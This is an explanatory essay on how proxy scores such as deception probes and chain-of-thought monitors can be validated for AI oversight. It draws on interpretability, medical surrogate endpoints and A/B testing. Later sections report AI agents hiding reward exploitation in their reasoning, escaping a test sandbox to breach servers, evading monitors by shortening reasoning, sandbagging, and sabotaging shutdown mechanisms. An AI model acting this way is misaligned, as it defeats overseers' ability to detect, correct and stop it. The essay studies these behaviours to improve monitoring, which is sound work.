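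In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. The researchers ablated each type of head in 12 models and measured how well the models learned tasks from a few examples. Ablating function-vector heads impaired learning more, especially in larger models. Some heads counted as both types, so ablating induction heads also removed some function-vector heads. When the researchers left those shared heads in place, ablating the other induction heads did much less damage.

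The study also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training and change later, which likely explains the original correlation. Induction heads may therefore help a model develop the mechanism it eventually relies on.

The two studies measured different outcomes, so the later one does not make the earlier one wrong. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted words late in a text than words near the beginning, and induction heads may still be important for that. But function-vector heads are the better explanation for learning from a few examples. Researchers could establish this only by ablating both kinds of head, because ablating a single component can show that it matters, but not that it matters most.

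### Why interventions mislead

Ablation can also miss a real cause when a network has more than one way to produce the same behaviour. Suppose either of two pathways is enough to make a model lie. Ablating either one alone leaves the lying rate unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both would eliminate the lies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and notes that remaining pathways can compensate for a missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

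Testing components in combination helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs to test. Researchers can also test in the other direction, by switching a pathway on where the behaviour is absent. In the example, activating either pathway in an honest run would produce a lie, so the test would detect both. This is one reason to patch in both directions, as Zou and colleagues did.

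An intervention can also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Setting a component's output to zero may be a drastic change if its usual value is far from zero. Replacing the output with its average or with a value from another run is usually gentler. Steering too strongly can cause the same problem. If a deception score normally ranges from −2 to 2, pushing it to 20 may change the behaviour dramatically but reveal little about the state's effect within its normal range, which is what an overseer wants to know.

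Patching only one direction within a component creates a subtler problem, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose a component has two activations, x and y. The value of x is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but x does not affect the later layers. Changing y would affect them, but y is always 0, so this route is dormant. Neither activation carries information about truth to the output.

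Now suppose a researcher finds that the direction (1, 1)/√2 distinguishes true statements from false ones, which it does because of x. The researcher takes a run with a false statement, where the activations are (−1, 0), and patches in the value along this direction from a run with a true statement, where they are (1, 0). To match the new value, the patch has to add 1 to both activations:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

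After the patch, y is 1, which it never is in normal use, and the output changes. This happens because the patch has moved information from an activation that does not normally affect the output into a pathway that is normally inactive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses this direction to represent truth, although it appears to.

The researcher could discover the mistake by patching the whole component. This would change the activations from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so y would stay at 0 and the output would not change. Patching the direction's x and y parts separately would also have no effect, since x does not influence the output and y is the same in both runs. When patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it, a dormant route is a likely explanation.

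## Whether changes in the score predict changes in the outcome

Overseers also use scores to decide what to do with a model. A developer might release whichever version has the lower deception score, or keep adjusting the training until the score falls, much as some anaesthetists reduce a dose until the bispectral index approaches 60. A score that predicts lies well can still be a bad guide to these decisions, because a change that lowers the score may not reduce lying. Medical researchers call a measure used this way a surrogate endpoint. They measure it in place of the outcome that matters so that they can decide sooner or more cheaply.

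### Drugs that suppressed the warning sign

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they often have premature beats from the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives.

The researchers first gave patients one or more of three drugs and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had fewer irregular beats on one of the drugs. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient the trial compared.

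The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the causes of death after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
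| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were more than twice as common among patients on the drugs. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so tracking these less serious events would not have revealed the danger. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

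The excess deaths came from two drugs in patients who had recently had heart attacks, so the trial does not show that suppressing irregular beats is always harmful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to heart conditions the trial had not studied. How well a surrogate works can depend on the treatment and on who receives it.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

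A few months before the trial's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To achieve this, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

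Once we know a patient's surrogate values, learning which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome. In the arrhythmia trial, this would mean that patients with the same history of irregular beats had the same risk of death on the drug as on the placebo. That could be true only if fewer irregular beats somehow made patients more likely to die.

The criterion is hard to check. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's practical conditions match the original definition only when the endpoints have two possible values, such as alive or dead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the conditions also ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. A patient who still has ten irregular beats an hour on a drug that suppresses them probably has a more damaged heart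 than someone who has ten on a placebo. Comparing these two patients is therefore not the same as setting the number of beats to ten in both.

The arrhythmia trial is the best-known example of the surrogate paradox, a term introduced in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007). In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. Chen and colleagues show that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several formal definitions of validity.

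The same thing could happen to a developer with a good deception probe. Imagine a model that lies in 5 of every 100 answers, and a probe that ranks lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.95. In earlier versions, each one-point fall in the average score went with 0.5 fewer lies per hundred answers. An update lowers the average score by 2 points, which predicts one lie fewer. But the update also makes the model more likely to claim that it has checked a source when it has not. The probe doesn't detect this kind of lie, and it adds two per hundred answers:

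change in lies = change the score predicts + change by other routes = −1 + 2 = +1

The model now lies in 6 of every 100 answers, although its deception score has improved. Suppose the developer tests the probe again, and it still has an AUROC of 0.95 for the four remaining lies of the old kind but 0.5 for the two new ones. Its overall AUROC would be (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.80. The probe would seem weaker but still useful, and its AUROC would not show that lying had increased.

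In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described conditions that would rule out the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as three questions, and answering "yes" to any of them is a reason for caution.

The treatment might harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate, as the update did. A confounder might also explain the association between surrogate and outcome. If instructions to deceive raise both the score and the number of lies, an update could lower the score without preventing any lies, so there would be no benefit to offset any harm it did elsewhere.

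VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. Suppose a model gives half its answers in routine conversations, where the score has no bearing on lying, and half in high-pressure ones, where each extra point means two more lies per hundred answers. An update lowers the score by 4 points in routine conversations and raises it by 1 in high-pressure ones. The average score falls by 1.5 points, but the model tells one more lie per hundred answers overall. This happens without a confounder or any effect of the update that bypasses the score, because the average combines two kinds of conversation that respond differently.

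### Learning from many changes

Some surrogates have predicted real benefits. US regulators approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec because of its effects on blood measurements, and long-term studies later found that it improved survival (Hsiao and Parast, 2026, *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*). *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives one success and one failure. The diabetes drug Jardiance won approval because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later researchers found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease, though this doesn't establish that lowering glucose prevented those deaths. Aducanumab won approval for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

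One way to judge a surrogate is to collect trials of many treatments and record each treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome. The surrogate has trial-level surrogacy if the first effect predicts the second. The unit of analysis is the trial rather than the patient. For an AI developer, each update would count as one trial.

In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse used this approach to define the surrogate threshold effect. Hsiao and colleagues describe it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a meaningful effect on the outcome, or at least no harm. If each one-point improvement in a deception score predicts 0.5 fewer lies per hundred answers, with a margin of error of one lie either way, the threshold is 2 points. After a smaller improvement, the developer could not rule out an increase in lying.

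Estimating this threshold requires many past trials. For researchers with only one, Hsiao and colleagues suggest asking how different the new situation would have to be for the paradox to occur. They start with the curve that related surrogate to outcome in the old study, generate many alternative curves within a certain distance of it, and apply each one to the surrogate values in the new study. The share of curves that predict harm estimates the risk. They call this share the "resilience probability", although a high value means that the conclusion is fragile. Researchers with one past study have to choose the maximum distance between the curves themselves, but Hsiao and Parast estimate it from the variation between several past studies.

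### Releasing a change without testing the outcome

Companies face a similar decision when they change an AI product. They can run an offline evaluation, in which the new version answers a fixed set of tasks, or an A/B test, which compares the old and new versions on randomly assigned users. A/B tests are slower, so companies would like to know when they can skip one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that this depends on trial-level surrogacy, meaning how well a change's effect on the evaluation score predicts its effect on users. Developers usually check whether an automated judge agrees with people about individual answers, or whether a benchmark ranks models as people would. Neither check shows that a change that raises the score will also help users.

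Prentice's criterion doesn't show this either. Schultzberg proves that the criterion can hold without trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa.

In the first half of the proof, each change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and, independently, is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome by 1 point. For any one change, the outcome equals the score multiplied by a constant, plus noise. If the change raises the score by 2 points and lowers the outcome by 1, the constant is −0.5. Among users with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on which version they had, so the criterion holds exactly. But across all changes, one that adds 2 points to the score is no more likely to raise the outcome than one that adds 1.

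In the second half, each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but each user's score and outcome also have separate noise. Two users can have the same score by chance when only one received the new version, and that user will have a better outcome on average. So the criterion fails, even though the change's average effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome.

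The link between a real score and outcome is unlikely to reverse at random from one change to the next. But the first example shows that a study of a single change, however many users it includes, cannot establish that the link will be the same for the next change.

### How noise hides a relationship

A company with records of past changes has only estimates of their true effects. Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation assesses whether its replies resolve customers' problems correctly, and the real outcome is whether customers stay satisfied for a week without contacting the company again or needing a human. R² measures the strength of the relationship as the share of the variation in outcome effects that a straight line based on the evaluation effects accounts for.

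In this example, the true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4, and noise adds 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09. True differences therefore make up 4/5 = 0.8 of the variance in the evaluation estimates and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 of the variance in the outcome estimates. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

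Noise in the tests can make a fairly strong relationship look weak. The company can correct for this by subtracting the noise variances, which it can estimate from the size of each test. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimates of R² averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53. The corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

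The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. This assumption is a particular danger in AI monitoring, where the same transcript often provides both the score and the outcome label, so the errors may be related. In one simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 looked like 0.98.

### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a decision rule. The company chooses a level of risk, such as 10%. It releases a change without an A/B test if the change has at most a 10% chance of failing to help users. It drops the change if it has at most a 10% chance of helping. It runs an A/B test on everything else.

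In the support example, the average change improves the evaluation by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05. If the true effects follow bell curves, the prediction for a new change is:

predicted outcome effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured evaluation effect − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. For a change that improves the evaluation by 2.94 points, the predicted effect is about 0.28 points. That is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. The company can therefore ship changes that gain at least 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect for this example. It rejects changes that lose more than 3.02 points. Under this rule, the company ships about 14% of changes, rejects 6% and runs an A/B test on the other 80%.

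These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg estimated it from 100 past changes with a target risk of 5%, the share of shipped changes that failed to help averaged 3.3% but exceeded the target in 20% of simulated histories. With 400 past changes, it exceeded the target in 6% of them.

A biased judge can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose that an automated judge accepts 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new version has a different style. It correctly rejects 95% of bad answers from both. If the true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%, the measured share falls by 0.25 percentage points. A larger evaluation would not correct this error, and would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. To find the bias, the company would need people to label answers from both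 versions.

Combining different kinds of change can also be misleading. Schultzberg describes two groups of changes, one with higher average effects on both the evaluation and the outcome. Evaluation effects do not predict outcome effects within either group, but combining the groups gives an R² of 0.81. Schultzberg sees an extreme version of this mistake in studies that validate a benchmark by comparing very different models. Such a benchmark may separate strong models from weak ones but not predict the effect of a small change to one of them.

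### Upworthy's headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 pairs of headlines from Upworthy, an American media company that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. For the evaluation, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was how often people clicked.

Changes in the ratings were almost unrelated to changes in clicks, with a corrected R² of 0.023. True differences made up 93% of the variance in the ratings and 74% of the variance in clicks, so noise does not explain the weak relationship. Under the rule, a headline could ship without an A/B test only if it improved by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes had to be tested.

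The rule correctly shipped nothing when the surrogate was poor, but this was an easy case. The evaluation measured clarity, and there was little reason to expect clearer headlines to attract more clicks. Because the rule shipped nothing, the data also could not show whether the changes it does ship are as safe as promised. Only simulations have tested that.

### Why the rule needs random audits

Once a company starts using the rule, it no longer measures outcomes for the changes it ships on the evaluation alone, which are the ones that could harm users. It still measures them for the changes it sends to an A/B test, but those results may look the same as before even if the score stops predicting the outcome for high-scoring changes.

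Schultzberg simulated this with a form of reward hacking, in which changes raise a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. From a certain point, evaluation gains above 2 percentage points made the outcome progressively worse. The simulated company shipped about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those failed to help users, although the rule was supposed to limit failures to 10%. A statistical monitor of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

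The solution is to run A/B tests anyway on some of the changes that the rule would ship. When Schultzberg audited a random 40% of these changes, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of simulations, usually within three or four rounds of changes. The selection has to be random because results from only the changes that looked suspicious would not represent the others.

The same gap can exist in a company's records before it adopts the rule. If the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an earlier screen, its records will leave out changes with low scores. In one of Schultzberg's examples, applying the noise correction to such records gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

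### When the outcome is a rare disaster

Several of these lessons apply to safety metrics such as deception scores. A developer who wants to use these scores to choose between updates needs evidence about past updates, not just past answers. The developer should group similar updates together, correct for noise and keep checking cases with low deception scores.

The outcome is much harder to measure. A support agent resolves or fails to resolve thousands of problems a day, but serious safety failures are rare. If a model causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and an update doubles this rate, an A/B test would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The two versions would cause about 70 serious failures during the test, and someone would have to recognise each one. To estimate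 trial-level surrogacy, the developer would need results like this for dozens or hundreds of updates.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *Hard, harder, hardest* notes that trials are especially long and expensive when the outcome is rare, which is one reason researchers look for surrogates. Researchers therefore often most need a surrogate when they have the least evidence to validate it.

Developers could instead study a more common and less serious failure, such as falsely telling a user that a test had passed. They would have enough cases to see whether updates that lower the deception score also reduce these false claims. But the common failure would be a surrogate for the serious one, and they would need a reason to think that the same updates affect both.

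Random audits are also slow to find rare failures. If a detector misses 50 deceptive transcripts in a million, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one. Audits of a manageable size can reveal that a detector misses common problems, but they provide little evidence about rare ones.

Schultzberg's rule would also need a different standard of risk. It limits the probability that a change fails to help, but doesn't account for how much harm the change might do. A 9% chance of slightly more unresolved complaints and a 9% chance of a disaster would both pass a 10% limit. Some safety failures are irreversible, unlike most product changes that turn out badly.

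### Choosing the highest scores

Selecting for a high score causes problems even if the score is an honest measurement. Suppose that a score is the sum of the target and independent noise, and that both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and the same variance. Then:

expected target = score × target variance / (target variance + noise variance) = score × 1/2

A response with a score of 4 has an expected target value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck. The score is still useful because a higher score always predicts a higher target, but the top-scoring responses will usually be worse than their scores suggest.

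Selecting from more responses can remove even this benefit if some of them exploit a flaw in the score. If each variance is 1, the best of 10 responses has an average score of about 2.2 and a target value of about 1.1, while the best of 10,000 has a score of about 5.4 and a target value of about 2.7. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its target value. A set of 10 responses will rarely include the trick. A set of 10,000 will include about ten responses that use it, and one of these will almost certainly be selected. Its score will be around 12, but its target value will be about 1.1, the same as for the best of 10.

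The correlation between score and target would have given little warning, because the trick is too rare among ordinary responses to affect it much. Strong selection still reliably picks responses that use the trick.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

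David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, so a score of 4 might predict a target value of only 2. In the extremal variant, the relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. The causal variant occurs when someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the target, like pushing a barometer's needle to prevent a storm. In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals deliberately exploits the measure.

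These variants need different responses. Reducing the noise in a score helps with the regressional variant but not with the barometer, which may already be very precise. Selecting less intensely helps with the first two variants, because luck contributes less to the selected scores and extreme cases become rarer. If developers train a model against a monitor, the model may learn to avoid detection without behaving better, so a low score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

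*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that correlation is the wrong thing to study when people optimise a surrogate. Its main example is the Watt governor, a device that kept steam engines at a steady speed. When the engine ran too fast, spinning weights moved outwards and reduced the supply of steam, and when it slowed, they let more steam in. This feedback matched the supply of steam to the demand for it.

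According to the talk, optimising a surrogate also relies on feedback. People change a system, check whether the surrogate has improved and change it again. This works as long as the target improves when the surrogate does. The overall correlation does not show when this stops happening. Suppose the target is 0, 2, 4, 6, 5 and 4 when the surrogate is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 0.76, but every increase in the surrogate after 3 makes the target worse.

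Trial-level surrogacy is closer to what the talk recommends, because it compares changes in the score with changes in the target. But if all of a developer's past updates had moved the score between 0 and 3, the relationship would have looked perfect, and the developer could not have told from the records that it should stop at 3. The developer would have to measure the target again as the score rose above 3.

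## The evidence needed before a proxy is used for oversight

Overseers can't keep measuring a target that nobody can measure directly, such as an intention to deceive, so they have to decide how much evidence they need before they rely on a score. The most permissive standard requires only accurate prediction. People install smoke alarms without a theory of fire, and perhaps an overseer can use a deception score without knowing what it measures or why the model misbehaves.

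### The smoke-alarm argument

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, defends a version of this argument for chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Critics worry that this text may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, but the paper argues that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. It argues that an overseer needs monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

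This kind of trust is justified for smoke alarms because they are used in stable conditions, manufacturers know their error rates, and anyone can check whether there is a fire.

Models can change in response to monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning. Penalising whatever a monitor flags could teach a model to conceal more, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers its misalignment monitor. This removes the direct pressure to conceal, but a developer who abandoned training runs with many flags would still be selecting models that avoid being flagged.

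A manufacturer can measure a fire alarm's error rates by lighting hundreds of test fires, but OpenAI has had fewer opportunities to test its monitoring system. In July 2026, its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through a strengthened version of the system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This was only one incident, and OpenAI had investigated it before running the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, adds that no independent validation has been published. In September, the monitors also caught a real escape within 15 minutes during a training run. That is better evidence because nobody had staged it, but the share of escapes the system misses can't be calculated from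 detected escapes alone.

When a proxy flags an action, an overseer can often check whether it happened. An escape, for example, leaves traces in network logs. Checking for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that actions alone may not reveal whether a poor result was deliberate or reflected a lack of ability.

The comparison also understates what people know about smoke alarms. Engineers know that an alarm responds to smoke particles, so they can predict that burnt toast will set it off and that a clean-burning alcohol fire may not, even in a house where neither has happened. They could not predict this from a record of correct alarms. Evidence that a score predicts behaviour is enough while new cases resemble the tested ones and someone keeps checking the outcomes. Outside those conditions, an overseer needs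 to know what the score depends on.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The evidence an overseer needs also depends on what they will do with the score. If they use it only to choose transcripts for human review, they need evidence only for the prediction claim. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a missed case is no worse than it would have been without the score, as long as reviewers still read some unflagged transcripts.

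OpenAI uses activation probes in this way, to flag as many potential problems as possible. Another model then reviews the flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest. According to Diario TI, OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The reviewing model checks activity from OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and from employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, without probes screening it first.

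Blocking an action also depends mainly on the prediction claim, since stopping a harmful command prevents the harm whatever produced the command. But the claim has to hold at the exact cut-off in use, and for models that may try to avoid detection. A false alarm interrupts legitimate work, while a miss may allow something irreversible. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an alert suggests a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is reasonable if a pause delays work by hours and a breach could do far more damage. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

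Certifying that a state is absent is much harder. It requires the measurement claim, and evidence that the score would have been high if the state had been present, even in a model that was hiding it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If a test that detects 95% of hidden goals, with a false-positive rate of 1%, finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.6%. If the test detects only half of the goals of the relevant kind, the probability falls to 5.3%, and if it can't detect that kind at all, the probability stays at about 10%. The overseer sees the same negative result in all three cases. Wrongly certifying that a state is absent is especially harmful because people then stop looking for it.

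A decision to release a model will often depend on all three claims. Users will put the model in situations that no test included, so the developer needs a reason to expect good test results to carry over. A known cause of the good behaviour is a better reason than a correlation from one set of tests. If the developer is using the score to help choose between versions, they also need evidence that past changes in the score predicted changes in the outcome. Releasing a dangerous model could cause widespread harm, while holding back a safe one costs revenue and delays its benefits. Restricted access and continued monitoring can limit the damage from a mistake, so the decision depends less on any one score.

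### Behavioural, functional and causal evidence

Gupta and colleagues also match evidence to use, although they start from research findings about models' behaviour rather than from scores. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence establishes how often a behaviour occurs in a particular setting, as judged in a particular way.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour consistently has a safety-relevant effect in realistic conditions. If the effect is on people, such as misleading them, the evidence should normally come partly from people and not only from an automated judge.
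- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes what produces the behaviour, using interventions and tests of alternative explanations.

Not every study has to work through these levels in order. Researchers can identify a narrow mechanism without first showing that it causes harm. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in models' activations that controlled whether the models refused requests. Ablating it stopped them from refusing harmful prompts but left their general abilities almost unchanged.

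Research on shutdown shows why the distinction matters. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which could suggest a drive for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The behavioural evidence is still valid, but a developer who accepted the first explanation might try to remove a drive the model didn't have instead of writing clearer instructions, which would have helped more.

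Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, further investigation and public disclosure of a problem. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment or regulating a model. Causal evidence is appropriate when a safety argument must hold in unfamiliar conditions. They present these pairings as a guide, since the right standard also depends on how bad false alarms are compared with misses.

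The measurement claim has no level of its own, but two of their recommendations help test it. Researchers should run discriminant tests, which check that a score stays low for cases that only resemble the target, such as sarcasm for a deception probe. They should also check what their labels mean. DeceptionBench, a set of deception tests, had a reported 97.1% agreement with human judgements, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to determine the truth. For causal claims, they ask researchers to intervene on the proposed mechanism, report failed attempts, and say in advance what result would prove them wrong.

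### Precaution and rigour

High standards of evidence could be dangerous when the risk is catastrophic, because missing a real threat would be far worse than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Casper and colleagues, who point out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels until long after the harms were apparent. The objection is especially strong for hidden goals and deception, which are hard to measure and therefore easy to neglect.

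Gupta and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't set a minimum standard for action. Behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They object to describing uncertain evidence as settled, because this can direct limited resources to the wrong problems and damage the credibility of safety research.

This is a good answer for measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse. It doesn't resolve disputes about more demanding ones, such as delaying a release for a year, where people may agree on how uncertain the evidence is and still disagree about whether to act.

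If a disaster would be severe enough, a high score from a poorly tested probe may justify extra caution, such as investigating every alarm, but a low score can't justify removing safeguards. Developers need much better evidence before they treat a low score as a sign of safety.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

To test whether prediction works well enough in practice, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Guan and colleagues create these in three ways.

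In intervention evaluations, researchers change a model's prompt, measure whether its behaviour changes, and test whether a monitor can detect the influence. They might add a hint to a multiple-choice question or mention a patient's own opinion in a request for a diagnosis. In process evaluations, they use problems with only a few known solutions. One physics problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three sets of concepts that lead to the answer. If the model answers correctly, its reasoning should mention one of these sets. In outcome-property evaluations, the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

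The researchers score each monitor with the formula:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The metric multiplies the true-positive rate (TPR) by the true-negative rate (TNR), which is the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Neither rate depends directly on how common the behaviour is, so the researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, the metric doesn't show how many flags will be correct in use, where misbehaviour may be rare. It can also give very different monitors the same score. A monitor with a TPR of 99% and a TNR of 50% scores 0.495, as does one with the rates reversed. The first could be useful for choosing transcripts to review, but it would be unsuitable for blocking actions because it would stop half of the acceptable ones.

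Intervention evaluations need a different formula because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose a model guesses randomly among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time when there is no hint. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of cases. The hint has raised the rate by 60 percentage points, which means that it must explain at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the matching answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets a full score of 1 for sensitivity, and one that flags fewer gets a proportionally lower score. The researchers then calculate:

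g-mean² = adjusted TPR × √(TNR with hint × TNR without hint)

The adjusted TPR is lenient. In this example, the hint actually influenced 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the matching answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still receive a perfect score. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks in which the behaviour is rare without the intervention, which reduces this problem.

OpenAI's paper "Monitoring Monitorability" found that most of the models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

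The researchers also checked whether their evaluations would detect a decline in monitorability. When they rewarded a model for making its reasoning uninformative, its monitorability dropped sharply, and its reasoning sometimes shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". When they penalised a model only for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on its reward, just one of 13 evaluations showed a decline, so a smaller set could easily have missed it.

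In the intervention tests described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the researchers use one sample of responses to find questions on which the intervention works and a separate sample to score the monitor. With a single sample, they would tend to select questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect. On the process tasks, Beam matched another model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Other developers can now use some of these evaluations.

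Such comparisons can show which model is easier to monitor, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that it is unclear what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given domain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. It offers these measures to complement, not replace, tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring.

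### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring results from earlier training runs did not carry over to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its written reasoning compared with previous models. In one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor sometimes led it to shorten its reasoning enough to escape detection. When instructed to sandbag, it could evade monitors built to catch sandbagging. It could also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that require little reasoning.

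Astra also became better at controlling its reasoning, for example by following instructions about what to write in it. Forkast reports that Astra's controllability score was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a warning sign, but controllability is only a proxy for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitorability test used.

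The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and was fairly confident that neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor a change in the model's architecture was the cause. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, questions OpenAI's claim that the fall in monitorability had little or nothing to do with recurrent depth, which lets a network do more internal computation before it writes anything. The correlation with unwritten reasoning doesn't rule out a change in architecture, which could have contributed to both.

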